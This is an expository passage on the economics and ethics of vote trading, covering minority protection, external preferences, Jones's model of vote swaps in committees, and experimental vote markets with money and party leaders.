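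The choice makes a large difference. Let p be the share of issues that the minority wins, so that each of its m members gets p and each of the M members of the majority gets 1 − p. If f is the square root, the best share is m²/(M² + m²), and if f is the logarithm, it is m/(M + m). For the club in which 60 members always outvote the other 41, the best shares are:

| Standard | Share of issues the minority should win |
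|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0% |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | 32% |
| Prioritarian, with logarithms | 41% |
| Maximin | 50% |

With logarithms, each group wins in proportion to its size.

In Casella and colleagues' laboratory experiment, members could divide a fixed number of votes among the issues as they liked, and minorities won between 24% and 33% of decisions. The highest figure came from committees with a majority of three and a minority of two. At that rate, the sum of utilities per issue falls from 3 to about 2.67, while each minority member goes from winning nothing to winning a third of the time.

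They also mention a justification that a utilitarian could accept. If a person's first win matters more to them than their tenth, giving the minority a few wins can raise the ordinary sum of utilities. But this departs from the standard model of vote trading, in which a voter's values add up across issues.

The prioritarian argument has a gap, because a group that loses every vote is not necessarily badly off. If the 41 are the richest people in the club, priority for the worse off might mean letting the 60 win everything. Anyone who thinks the 41 should still win occasionally needs another reason. One possible reason is that people who never win may stop accepting the group's decisions. Casella and colleagues cite a writer on Northern Ireland and the Balkans who argues that majority rule was part of the problem there. This is a serious argument, but it is about the consequences of shutting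 a group out, which a utilitarian could include in the sum.

### When the minority cares most

Minorities that win some of the time can use vote trading to protect themselves, as the Southern Democrats do in Buchanan and Tullock's radio-time example (available on Econlib).

Suppose instead that 49% of voters passionately want to ban the party from the radio and 51% mildly oppose the ban. The 49% can get the ban passed by promising their votes on other measures. Trading favours whichever side cares more, so it protects a threatened group only if the group and its allies care more than its opponents do.

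American gun policy is a real case of an intense minority prevailing, although people disagree about whether it is defending itself or imposing risks on others. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found that 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate failed to pass them in April 2013. *The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that politicians respond to people who vote on a single issue. Single-issue voting resembles implicit logrolling, because these voters give up their influence over a candidate's other positions.

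Bouton and colleagues test the idea on US senators, who serve six-year terms, with a third of the seats up for election every two years. This lets them compare senators in the last two years of their terms with colleagues who vote on the same measures but don't face an election soon. They also compare each senator's votes at different points in a term.

| Issue | Years | Stronger single-issue minority | Change in the last two years of a term |
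|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1994–2012 | Gun-rights supporters | Democrats are 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights |
| Environment | 1971–2012 | Environmentalists | Republicans are 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for regulation |
| Reproductive rights | 1997–2012 | Neither side | No clear change in either party |

They find no such shift among senators who are retiring or hold safe seats, which suggests that fear of losing the election is the cause. But the estimates for retiring Democrats are too imprecise to rule out a similar shift on guns. The shifts also seem concentrated in states where the single-issue minority is neither very small nor very large.

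The study gives good evidence that intensity affects how politicians vote, though the effect on environmental votes is small. It doesn't show that the minority's influence makes people worse off in total. If 90% of people support a measure and 10% oppose it, defeating it raises the sum of utilities when opponents care, on average, more than nine times as much as supporters. Bouton and colleagues don't measure how much each side cares. How strongly people feel also doesn't always match how much they have at stake. If background checks prevent some deaths, the people who would be saved don't know it, so they have no special reason to vote on the issue. And gun owners may expect a measure to harm them more than it would.

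### Preferences about other people's lives

Another objection is that some preferences should not count, however strong they are. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that the distribution of goods and opportunities should respect only personal preferences, because counting external ones would be a kind of double counting.

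Suppose Dana and Eli both want the only spare office and would each gain 5 from having it. Farah will never use it but likes Dana, and would gain 3 from her getting it. The sum of utilities is therefore 8 if Dana gets the office and 5 if Eli does. Dana's interest counts once through her own preference and again through Farah's, and Eli loses the office because he is less popular.

Leaving out external preferences can change whether a vote trade counts as an improvement. Suppose X and Y would each ban something noisy that other members do at home. Voter 1 gains 1 from each ban because of the quiet and 2 more because of disapproval of how those members live. If we count everything, a is 3 and the trade that defeats both bans lowers the sum of utilities by 2. If we count only the quiet, a is 1 and the trade raises the sum by 2, provided the traders' own preferences are all personal.

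But much of politics is about other people. A councillor without children who wants better schools has an external preference, and so does one who wants to keep a despised group out of them. Dworkin's rule would exclude both. Sen and Williams mention the milder option of giving personal preferences more weight than external ones. In one of their examples, Mr A doesn't want to read a book, and he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They see no reason to count his wish about her reading as more important just because it is stronger.

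Harsanyi, although a utilitarian, proposed leaving out only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill doesn't oblige anyone to help satisfy ill will. For a committee, this seems a better rule than Dworkin's because it still counts the councillor's concern for schools.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of what can happen if every preference counts. A prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable, so the sum of utilities might favour removing the minority. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses this case and the reply by the utilitarian R. M. Hare. Hare thought that real persecutors never have desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. He added that ordinary moral principles are meant for cases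 we are likely to meet, so a conflict with them in a far-fetched case is not a fair test of utilitarianism.

Chang answers that the desires don't have to be intense if there are enough persecutors. If each victim would lose 1,000 and each persecutor would gain 1, removing the victims raises the sum when there are more than 1,000 persecutors for each victim. That ratio is plausible when there are very few victims.

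The problem remains under maximin or a prioritarian standard. Chang describes a case of Sen's in which the government either transfers some of person 2's wealth to person 1, who is poorer, or lets person 1 torture person 2 for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person's utility is the same in both outcomes. Any standard that depends only on utilities must therefore rank the outcomes equally, however much priority it gives to the worse off.

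A utilitarian can also defend a fixed list of rights that no vote or trade may override. People who know that their neighbours could bargain away their safety would live in fear, so taking such decisions off the agenda may raise the sum of utilities in the long run. This argument is plausible in most societies, but it makes the victims' protection depend on predicting how everyone else would react. Excluding malicious preferences from the sum protects victims more directly, though someone then has to judge people's motives. Vote trades can't help with that judgment, because they show which issue each trader cares about more but not why.

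The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any standard that considers more than people's utilities must sometimes favour an option that makes everyone worse off. Chang replies that a theory of fairness can put the Pareto principle first and apply its other principles only when people's interests conflict. A committee could apply this by accepting any trade that everyone prefers, whatever their motives, and ignoring malicious preferences only when a trade makes someone worse off.

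### An equal vote

Some people value equal votes for their own sake. Utilitarians reply that they too treat people equally. Hovenkamp calls the duty to weigh each person's preferences equally "procedural equality" and says it is central to nearly every form of utilitarianism. On this view, a voter with more at stake on an issue should have more influence over it, because a unit of utility counts the same whoever has it.

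But counting people's utilities equally does not give them an equal say. In the earlier example of a single proposal, Bob's preferred outcome has the higher sum because he cares more than Ann and Alex combined. If he felt this strongly about everything, he would decide every issue alone, and the others might reasonably complain that their opinions no longer mattered.

*Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* objects to vote markets on the grounds that people's views about what the group should decide have "equal normative authority". A more familiar complaint, which Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes from the philosopher Debra Satz, is that poor people would sell their votes to the rich. That complaint doesn't apply when voters exchange votes only for other votes, because everyone starts with one vote on each issue.

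It is less clear whether such an exchange is compatible with equal authority. In the two-issue example, every voter still has two ballots after the trade. But voter 1, who could have defeated either issue before, can no longer change either result.

A defender of the trade can point out that voters 2 and 3 agreed to it freely and that voter 1 had no right to their support. If both had instead come to believe that X and Y were bad ideas, voter 1 would have lost in the same way. Equal votes on each issue also don't guarantee equal influence, as the example of the 41 club members shows. Someone who wants people to have an equal say over the whole agenda might therefore allow them to move votes between issues.

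The disagreement depends partly on what a vote is for. If votes represent the voters' interests, it makes sense for voter 2 to give up a small interest in X to protect a larger one in Y. If votes express judgements about what the committee should do, the trade is harder to defend. X fails by 2 votes to 1 even though two of the three members think it should pass, because voter 2 votes according to voter 3's judgement about X instead of their own.

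Voter 2's consent doesn't fully answer this objection. Chang argues that liberals should let people give up rights, such as the right to read a particular book, by agreement. But a decision not to read a book mainly affects the person who makes it, whereas a vote helps decide what happens to everyone. Voter 1 can therefore object to the exchange even though both traders wanted it. With a = 1, a committee that banned trading for this reason would lose 2 units of total utility, and its members would have to decide whether an equal say on each issue was worth that loss.

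## Estimates of how often a vote-for-vote trade raises the sum

A committee loses by banning vote trading only if trades tend to do more good than harm. We can't tell from the two-issue example whether they do, because the trade raises the sum of utilities when a = 1 and lowers it when a = 3. In a 2025 article in *Social Choice and Welfare*, Matthew Jones averages over all the committees that chance might produce to work out how often we should expect a one-for-one swap to raise the sum, and by how much.

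### Jones's model

The committee has an odd number of voters, n, and votes on two issues. Each voter has a value between −1 and 1 on each issue. Every voter's pair of values comes independently from the same probability distribution. Everyone knows this distribution, but nobody knows anyone else's values. A voter's two values can be correlated, so that people who support one issue tend to support the other. Jones's numbers are for n = 11.

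Two voters then get a chance to trade. Each can offer a vote on issue 1 for a vote on issue 2, the reverse, both or neither, and they swap if their offers match. They act as if nobody else will trade. Jones counts a failed issue as −u instead of 0, so all the gains and losses are twice as large as in the standard model.

Take a voter who is considering giving up a vote on issue 2 for one on issue 1. Let p₁ be the probability that the swap changes the result on issue 1, and p₂ the probability that it changes the result on issue 2. By the formula for the expected gain in the first section, the voter should trade if

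|u₂| / |u₁| < p₁ / p₂.

The cut-off p₁/p₂ depends on which side the voter takes on each issue and on the direction of the trade, so a full strategy has eight cut-offs. These also depend on the partner's cut-offs, because those determine which partners are willing to trade. Jones looks for a Nash equilibrium in which both voters use the same strategy and neither could do better by changing it. He proves that there is always an equilibrium in which trades can change results. There is also a trivial equilibrium in which nobody makes an offer because nobody would accept it. Some peculiar distributions have several non-trivial equilibria, but Jones conjectures that reasonable distributions have only one.

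The equilibrium is simple if the distribution is symmetric, meaning that (x, y) is always as likely as (−x, −y). Each issue then has even odds of passing, and a partner is as likely to disagree about one issue as about the other. This makes p₁ equal to p₂, so the cut-off is 1. Voters therefore offer their vote on the issue they care less about in exchange for a vote on the issue they care more about, which Jones calls the naive strategy.

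Voters may behave less predictably when one side is more popular. In one of Jones's examples, 70% of voters oppose issue 1 on average, and opinion on issue 2 is evenly divided. A voter with values of (0.8, 0.4) can expect to gain from a swap in either direction, while a voter with values of (−0.9, 0.4) should refuse both. The difference arises because supporters of issue 1 are more likely to be one vote short of winning than one vote ahead. Among the nine voters outside the trade, a 5–4 split against issue 1 is 7/3 times as likely as a 5–4 split in favour. A supporter therefore has more to gain from a second vote on issue 1 than to lose by giving away their only one, and the reverse is true for an opponent.

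### The uniform case

Suppose the two issues are independent and all values between −1 and 1 are equally likely. A voter's average intensity on an issue is then 1/2. Traders have an average intensity of 2/3 on the issue they gain and 1/3 on the issue they give up, because these are the averages of the larger and the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1.

Consider a trader with intensity h on the issue they gain and l on the issue they give up. If the swap reverses the result on the first of these, the effects are:

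- The trader gains 2h.
- The partner loses 2 × 1/3 on average.
- The losing bystanders outnumber the gaining ones by one, so the bystanders together lose 2 × 1/2 on average.

If the swap reverses the result on the issue the trader gives up, the trader loses 2l, the partner gains 2 × 2/3 on average, and the bystanders again lose 2 × 1/2. Each reversal has the same probability p, so the expected change in the sum is

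2p[(h − 1/3 − 1/2) + (−l + 2/3 − 1/2)] = 2p(h − l − 2/3).

The trade therefore helps the group, on average, only if the trader's two intensities differ by more than 2/3. A voter with intensities of 0.9 and 0.1 meets this condition, but a voter with 0.9 and 0.4 is also willing to trade, even though the difference is too small. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by more than 2/3 with probability (1/3)², so only 1/9 of trades help.

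With 11 voters, p is the chance that the partner disagrees about the issue (1/2) times the chance that the other nine voters split 5–4 in the way needed (126/512), or about 0.123. The average trade then has these effects:

| | Expected change in utility |
|---|---|
| Two traders together | +0.164 |
| Nine bystanders together | −0.246 |
| Whole committee | −0.082 |

Committee size affects only p. There is an expected loss at every size, about 0.167 with 3 voters and 0.027 with 101.

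If chance decides who gets to trade, each of the 11 voters can expect to lose about 0.0075 from a trade. A ban on trading would then be an ex ante Pareto improvement, so one could support it without comparing different people's utilities.

The figure of 1/9 is the share of trades that look good on average to someone who knows one trader's values but not the partner's, not the share that turn out well. For someone who knows both traders' intensities, the share that look good on average is 1/6, because a trade is good on average if the two traders' differences add up to more than 1.

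With 11 voters, about 77% of trades change neither result, 22% change one and 1.5% change both. About 10% of trades raise the sum of all voters' utilities and 13% lower it. Someone who watched only a handful of trades could easily conclude that trading was good for the group.

Fully informed voters would agree only to swaps that reverse both results. For a randomly matched pair, those swaps lower the sum by 2/3 on average, so voters' ignorance of one another's preferences does not explain the expected harm in the uniform case.

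### How strongly the committee feels

Jones also tries two other symmetric distributions with independent issues, one in which most voters are close to indifferent and one in which most feel strongly. The last two columns of the table give his results, and the other figures follow from his distributions. A trader's "gap" is the difference between their two intensities.

| Voters | Average intensity | Traders' average gap | Gap needed to help the group | Trades that help | Expected change in the sum |
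|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly indifferent | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 24.5% | −0.033 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 11.1% | −0.082 |
| Mostly passionate | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.07 | None | −0.197 |

Traders gain the same amount on average in the passionate and indifferent committees. The results differ because bystanders lose twice as much in the passionate one. In that committee, a trader with an average partner would need a gap of more than 1 for the swap to help the group, which is impossible because intensities lie between 0 and 1. A swap could still help if both traders had unusually large gaps.

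For distributions like these, the expected change in the sum is

2p × (2 × traders' average gap − 2 × average intensity).

Trading therefore raises the expected sum if the average trader gains more from the exchange than the average voter has at stake on one issue. Voters' intensities must be very unequal for this to happen. Casella and Macé also conclude from their survey of the research that vote trading is typically inefficient.

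In the example where 70% of voters oppose issue 1, about 18.5% of trades help, and the average trade lowers the sum by 0.054.

In Jones's most favourable example, preferences are highly skewed. On each issue, about half the voters are mildly in favour, with an average intensity of 1/6, and the other half are strongly opposed, with an average intensity of 5/6. Most traders want an extra vote against the issue they care more about, and many of the votes they receive come from lukewarm supporters. About 95% of trades help the group, and the average trade raises the sum by 1.023. As the skew increases, the share of helpful trades approaches 100%.

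Majority voting works very badly here because it passes each issue half the time, even though opponents care five times as much as supporters. Rejecting both issues would raise the expected sum by about 4.6, more than four times as much as the average trade does. A committee that knew its members' preferences were this lopsided would do better to require a large supermajority than to rely on a trade.

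### Preferences from a survey

To find out which of these distributions is closest to real life, Jones used data from the American National Election Studies, which regularly survey voters. Respondents to the 2020 survey rated ten issues, including background checks for gun buyers, vaccine requirements in schools, greenhouse gas emissions and a universal basic income, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Jones smoothed the answers into a continuous distribution for each of the 45 possible pairs of issues and calculated which trades voters would offer.

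Many of the cut-offs were close to those of the naive strategy. About a third of the trades helped the group, and the average trade lowered the sum by 0.08.

These figures are better evidence than figures from an invented distribution, but nobody in the survey traded votes. The calculation predicts what ordinary voters would do if they sat on a committee and followed Jones's equilibrium. Legislators may have different preferences, and they can choose when to trade and with whom.

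Opinion on many of the issues was also lopsided, so a trade was unlikely to change the result. If 90% of voters support a measure, the chance that nine of them split 5–4 in favour is less than 1%, compared with 25% when opinion is evenly divided. The average of −0.08 therefore reflects both how often trades change results and how much harm those changes do.

A more serious problem is that Jones treats the survey answers as utilities. Even if "strongly" means the same to everyone, this assumes that the step from "slightly" to "moderately" is as large as the step from "moderately" to "strongly". Changing the size of the steps can reverse the conclusion.

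Suppose a third of voters care slightly about an issue, a third moderately and a third strongly, with equal numbers for and against at each level. The committee votes on two independent issues of this kind, and only voters who care more about one than the other will trade.

| Score for slightly, moderately, strongly | Traders' average gap | Average intensity | Effect of trading on the expected sum |
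|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | 2 | Lowers it |
| 1, 3, 9 | 5.33 | 4.33 | Raises it |

The voters give the same answers and make the same trades in both cases. If people who feel strongly have much more at stake than the survey scale suggests, Jones's method underestimates the benefits of trading. We cannot tell from the survey answers alone whether they do.

### Charging people to trade

The trades that help the group most also benefit the traders most. Jones therefore suggests that a charge could deter harmful trades. In the uniform case, he proposes charging each trader 2/3, so that only voters with a gap of more than 2/3 would trade.

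We have to read this 2/3 as a difference in intensity, because a fee of 2/3 in expected utility would stop all trading. With 11 voters, a swap usually doesn't change the result, so even a trader with the largest possible gap in intensity expects to gain only 0.246. A fee of about 0.164 would deter everyone with a gap below 2/3.

Even this fee is higher than it needs to be. Jones calculated the 2/3 for a trader whose partner has an average gap, but the partner would have to pay the fee too, and so would also have a large gap. If everyone who trades has a gap of at least t, the average partner's gap is t + (1 − t)/3. A trader with a gap of exactly t then breaks even for the group when

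t + t + (1 − t)/3 = 1,

which gives t = 0.4. A fee of about 0.098 is enough to put off voters with smaller gaps. At this level, 36% of voters are willing to trade, compared with 11% under Jones's charge, and the total expected gain to the group is nearly four times as large. (This counts the fees as transfers within the committee. If the money were wasted, that would have to come off the gain.)

A flat fee works less well when the distribution of preferences is asymmetric. The gap needed to help the group depends on which side of each issue the trader is on, so a flat fee may stop some good trades and let some bad ones through. Jones notes that in extreme cases the committee would have to pay certain voters to trade. In his skewed example, almost every trade already helps the group, so a fee would mostly prevent good trades. The committee also has to know the distribution of its members'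 preferences before it can set the fee.

### More than one trade

Jones's main results are for a single swap in a committee where nobody else trades. He also tries pairing all but one of the voters at random and letting every pair trade. An exact solution is difficult because the votes are no longer independent, so he uses an approximation that treats them as independent. The naive strategy is still an equilibrium for symmetric distributions, and most of his results change only slightly. In the skewed example, each trade is less likely to change an outcome, so the gains are smaller.

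A rough calculation shows why widespread trading can still harm a large committee in the uniform case. Half the pairs trade. On any one issue, half the voters then have one vote, a quarter have two and a quarter have none. The people with two votes care more than average, so the average of votes times intensity rises from 0.5 to 0.583. But fewer people now decide the issue, which makes the result more erratic. In a large committee, the expected sum is proportional to

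(average of votes × intensity) / √(average of votes²).

This is 0.5/1 = 0.5 without trading and 0.583/√1.5, or about 0.476, with trading. The expected sum therefore falls by about 5%, because the extra noise outweighs the benefit of giving more votes to people who care more.

Charroin and Vanberg simulated larger deals between short-sighted voters who know one another's preferences. They generated 10,000 sets of uniform payoffs for each combination of committee size (3 or 5 voters) and number of projects (3 to 18), and limited each deal to at most six projects. Without deals, simple majority gives voters twice the expected payoff of unanimity in a committee of three and six times as much in a committee of five. With deals, unanimity gave voters higher payoffs than simple majority when there were enough projects.

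One of their examples shows how majority rule can lose its advantage:

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Voter 2 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sum | −6 | 2 | 3 |

Without a deal, only C passes, and the sum is 3. Voters 1 and 3 then agree to support both A and B. All three projects pass, and the payoffs change from (−4, 4, 3) to (−3, −2, 4). Each trader gains 1, voter 2 loses 6, and the sum falls to −1.

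People in Charroin and Vanberg's laboratory experiment were more considerate than the simulated voters. Groups of three, voting on three projects, reached only some of the predicted deals. They were less likely to make a deal that lowered the total payoff than one that raised it, and less likely to make a complicated deal than a simple one. Concern for others and difficulty working out complicated deals may both have limited the losses from trading.

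This suggests that Jones may overestimate how often people make harmful trades, since his voters care only about their own payoffs. But even a considerate voter can't tell which trades would hurt others without knowing what those others want. Without that knowledge, the voter's best policy in the symmetric cases is to trade only when they have a lot to gain.

### Voters who expect to meet again

Members of a real committee usually vote together for years, which gives them a reason to consider the people they might harm. Charroin and Vanberg describe a model by Macé and Treibich (2024) in which a committee repeatedly votes on single projects. Members can sustain an arrangement where they support projects that raise the total payoff and oppose the rest, unless doing so goes strongly against their own interests. They accept small losses because they expect to benefit from later projects.

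*Strategic Behaviour in Political Bargaining*, a doctoral thesis by Godo Luque (2025), includes a chapter written with Vincent Anesi on legislators whose preferences are private, as in Jones's model, but change over time. The legislators can revise policy in every period and have neither money nor binding contracts. If they are patient enough, they can still sustain agreements that would otherwise require payments, because their expectations about future votes take the place of money. Godo Luque presents this as an answer to the paradox of vote trading, since efficient agreements can last.

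Both models show that patient voters can avoid the losses that short-sighted trading causes, but neither estimates how often real committees do, so they give no figure to compare with Jones's. They do give a reason not to apply his results to a close-knit committee that will keep meeting for a long time.

### When every vote changes the policy

A yes-or-no vote has a sharp threshold, so one vote can reverse the result and votes beyond a majority have no effect. The working paper *Logrolling and the power of single-mindedness* (Samsonov, Solé-Ollé and Xefteris, 2023) removes this threshold by having a committee decide how far each reform should go as well as its direction. Jones explains that the number of votes then determines the strength of the reform, so votes behave more like goods in an ordinary market.

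According to the abstract in Samsonov's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), logrolling improves the welfare of every committee member. The logrolling market has an essentially unique competitive equilibrium, which is also the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If there are enough issues, a member who cares about only one of them fully dictates policy on it.

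Removing the threshold doesn't protect bystanders from every trade, though. Suppose the committee in the two-issue example carries out each proposal in proportion to its share of the votes. X and Y each get two thirds of the votes before the swap and one third after it. Voters 2 and 3 each go from −4/3 to −2/3, while voter 1 falls from 4a/3 to 2a/3. The sum changes by (4 − 2a)/3, so the swap still raises it when a = 1 and lowers it when a = 3. A gain for every member must therefore depend on something more than proportional policy, such as a market in which all members trade.

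Related research on power-sharing supports this. In *Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems*, Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2021) note that trading improves welfare in theory if voters' utility is proportional to their favourite party's share of the vote. They add that trading votes for money under majority rule may be harmful, especially when voters' preferences are about equally strong. Jones thinks trading works better under power-sharing because voters who give up a vote and lose still keep some representation, whereas under majority rule they get none. His estimates are therefore more relevant to a committee deciding whether to build a dam than to one dividing a budget between dams and roads.

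## Votes bought with money or with a budget of points

When voters can trade votes only for other votes, they have no simple way to compensate a bystander, but with money they can pay the bystander directly. If an extra dollar adds one unit to anyone's utility, however much money they already have, then the winners from any change that raises the sum of utilities can pay the losers enough to make it a Pareto improvement.

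To see why, let d<sub>i</sub> be voter i's gain or loss before any payments, and let D be the total of these over all N voters. Give each voter

D/N − d<sub>i</sub>,

where a negative amount means that the voter pays. The payments add up to zero, and everyone ends up D/N better off. If D is negative, no set of payments can benefit everyone, because payments only move money around.

In the two-issue example with a = 1, the trade costs voter 1 $2 and is worth $2 to each of voters 2 and 3, so D is 2. If voters 2 and 3 each pay voter 1 $1.33, all three end up 67 cents better off than without the trade. With a = 3, voter 1 loses $6, which is more than voters 2 and 3 could pay out of their combined gain of $4. But voter 1 could pay each of them $2.50 not to trade, which would leave all three better off than if the trade went ahead. Money therefore removes most of the disagreement between the Pareto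 tests and the sum. All four outcomes were Pareto efficient when voters could trade only votes, but once they can pay one another, only an outcome with the highest sum is efficient.

### Compensation that nobody pays

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed using this idea to judge policies. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never actually pay them. Hovenkamp explains that economists wanted a test that didn't require comparing people's utilities but was less strict than Pareto's, since almost every government policy hurts somebody. The test became the basis of cost–benefit analysis.

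The trade with a = 1 passes the test even if nobody compensates voter 1, who might reasonably object. Hovenkamp notes that requiring compensation would defeat the purpose of programmes meant to transfer wealth from one group to another. That is a good reason not to require it for every policy, but such a transfer then needs a separate argument in its favour, because the test cannot establish that the transfer is good.

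The test also measures gains in dollars, which can rise while total utility falls, as in Hovenkamp's example of ten wealthy people and ten poor ones. The fact that people buy insurance is evidence that a dollar matters less to a person as they get richer. Someone may pay $100 to insure against a loss that costs $60 on average, which makes sense if money would matter more to them after the loss.

If voter 1 is poor, and a dollar is worth three times as much to them as to the others, the trade without compensation adds 4 units of utility and takes away 6. If voter 1 is paid $2.67 for a loss worth $2, they are better off however much a dollar is worth to them. So the test avoids comparisons of utility only when the winners do pay, and then Pareto's original test is enough. The reply that people who lose from one policy will gain from the next is the argument from ex ante Pareto improvement,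 and it doesn't help people who keep losing.

### A sale that benefits everyone but has no price

The proposal that Ann values at 12, Alex at 10 and Bob at −30 passes by 2 votes to 1 and lowers the sum by 8. If Bob can buy votes, several deals would defeat it:

| | Ann | Alex | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale, proposal passes | 12 | 10 | −30 | −8 |
| Bob buys both votes for 13 each | 13 | 13 | −26 | 0 |
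| Bob buys only Alex's vote, for 11 | 0 | 11 | −11 | 0 |

All three prefer that Bob buy both Alex's and Ann's votes rather than neither. But Bob needs only one more vote to control the decision, so he has no reason to pay for two. If he buys only Alex's, the sum of utilities still rises by 8, although Ann, who is not part of the trade, loses 12.

An ordinary market, in which everyone trades at a single price, doesn't work here either, because no price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number people want to buy. Casella and Macé go through the possible prices. Below 10, Bob wants a vote but nobody will sell. Between 10 and 12, Alex is willing to sell, but once he does, Ann's vote is worthless and she wants to sell too, so two votes are for sale while Bob wants only one. The same is true between 12 and 30, and above 30 Bob no longer wants to buy. Economists have found the same problem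 in all vote markets with more than two voters and at least one on each side.

One solution is to have somebody organise the market. Casella and Macé describe a model by Philipson and Snyder (1996) in which a floor manager collects offers and allows a sale only if every member of the majority agrees. The majority members share the revenue equally. Bob could offer Ann and Alex 14 each, and both would accept. Because every majority member has a veto, any sale that goes through is a Pareto improvement.

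The veto can also block a change that raises the sum. Suppose five voters value a proposal at −4, −4, 1, 1 and 5. It passes by 3 to 2, although defeating it would raise the sum by 1. The two opponents would pay up to 8 between them, or about 2.67 to each supporter. The two supporters who value the proposal at 1 would accept this, but the one who values it at 5 would veto the sale.

Unequal payments would solve the problem. If the opponents paid 1.25 to each lukewarm supporter and 5.25 to the keen one, they would spend 7.75 and all five voters would gain. But the floor manager would have to know who was keen, and every supporter would have a reason to pretend to be. Without the veto, the opponents could buy one lukewarm supporter's vote for 2. The sum of utilities would rise by 1, but the keen supporter would lose 5 and receive no payment.

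### Bidding for a majority of the votes

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey study a market without an organiser in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*. They get around the lack of an equilibrium price by letting voters randomise between buying and selling, and by requiring supply to match demand only on average. If voters want more votes than are for sale, a random draw decides which orders are filled, and no order is filled in part.

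Suppose Ann, Alex and Bob have intensities of 12, 10 and 30 as before, but each knows only their own side and thinks each of the others is equally likely to be for or against. The equilibrium price is 3. Alex offers to sell, Bob tries to buy one vote, and Ann is equally likely to do either.

Ann is willing to randomise because she expects 7.5 whether she tries to buy a vote or sell hers. If she tries to buy, she and Bob have the same chance of getting Alex's vote. She ends up with 12 − 3 = 9 if she gets it, and with 6 on average if Bob does, since he has an even chance of agreeing with her. If she tries to sell, Bob will control the decision whichever vote he buys. She then expects 6 from the decision, plus 1.5 from an even chance of selling her vote for 3.

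Bob is in control three quarters of the time and Ann one quarter. The expected sum is 38.75, slightly less than the 39 under majority rule. The market would do better only if Bob's intensity were above 32.

Larger committees behave similarly. Only the two voters with the strongest preferences try to buy votes, each seeking a bare majority, and everyone else sells. Votes do move to people who care more, as supporters of vote markets hoped, but whenever any votes are traded, one voter ends up with a majority and decides for the whole committee.

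Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey prove that majority rule gives a higher expected sum of utilities than a vote market in large enough groups, if voters with strong preferences are equally likely to be on either side. With 501 voters, a typical voter gets their way about 51.8% of the time under majority rule, compared with 50.1% in the market. The market can still do better, but one voter's intensity would have to be about 20 times the average. If all intensities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, majority rule does better at every committee size.

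They also ran the market with students at Caltech, in committees of five and nine. One of the two students with the strongest preferences bought a majority in 62.5% of rounds in the smaller committees but only 10% in the larger ones. These figures rose to 80% and 20% in the last part of each session, so the students seem to have needed practice. The market did significantly worse than majority rule whenever several students had strong preferences, and significantly better in only one of the eight combinations of committee size and preference intensities.

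### When one side is known to be larger

In many votes, everyone knows which side is larger but not how much each person cares. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2012) finds that the voter who cares most on each side then tries to buy a majority, while nearly everyone else sells. The majority's bidder has to buy votes from allies to stop them from selling to the minority. The two bidders have similar chances of success, so the size of each side hardly matters.

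*Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) gives an example with five voters in which each minority voter has an intensity of 2 and each majority voter an intensity of 1. One minority voter always tries to buy two votes, one majority voter tries to buy two votes with probability 2/3, and everyone else sells. The minority therefore wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, whether it has one member or two.

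| Minority members | Sum if the majority wins | Sum if the minority wins | Expected sum in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |

The market beats majority rule when the minority has two members and does much worse when it has one.

Casella and Turban show that in very large electorates with a market for votes, the minority wins about half the time, whether it makes up 40% of voters or 10%. If intensities on both sides come from the same distribution, the larger side almost always has more at stake in total, so nearly all of these minority victories lower the sum of utilities. Voters get about 83% of the expected utility they would get under majority rule when the minority is 40%, and about 56% when it is 10%. Casella and Turban accept that the market could improve on majority rule if minority voters typically cared much more than majority voters.

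Party leaders might do better, because each can consider the interests of everyone on their side. In the 2014 version of *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, Casella, Palfrey and Turban tested both a vote market and bargaining between leaders, with students in New York and at Caltech. In the market sessions, three students faced two, and each had a value between 1 and 100. In the leader sessions, two students bargained, and each had a single value that stood for a whole side. In four of these sessions one leader held three votes and the other held two, and in the other six each leader held one vote.

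A minority leader has a reason to bid less than the decision is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 60, and they know only that the majority leader's value lies somewhere between 0 and 100. A bid of b succeeds with probability b/100 and, if it succeeds, gains the minority leader 60 − b, so the best bid is 30. In general, the minority leader bids half their value, and votes change hands only if the minority's value is at least twice the majority's. The minority therefore wins too rarely when leaders bargain, unlike in the market, where it wins too often.

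| Theoretical prediction | Market | Unequal sides with leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Minority wins | 52.5% | 25% |
| Minority would win if the sum were always as high as possible | 22.5% | 50% |
| Expected sum, as a share of the highest possible | 84% | 94% |
| The same share under majority rule | 95% | 75% |

As predicted, the students' payoffs were lower than under majority rule in all six market sessions and higher in all ten sessions with leaders. But the market lowered payoffs by less than the theory predicted, because the minority won less often than expected.

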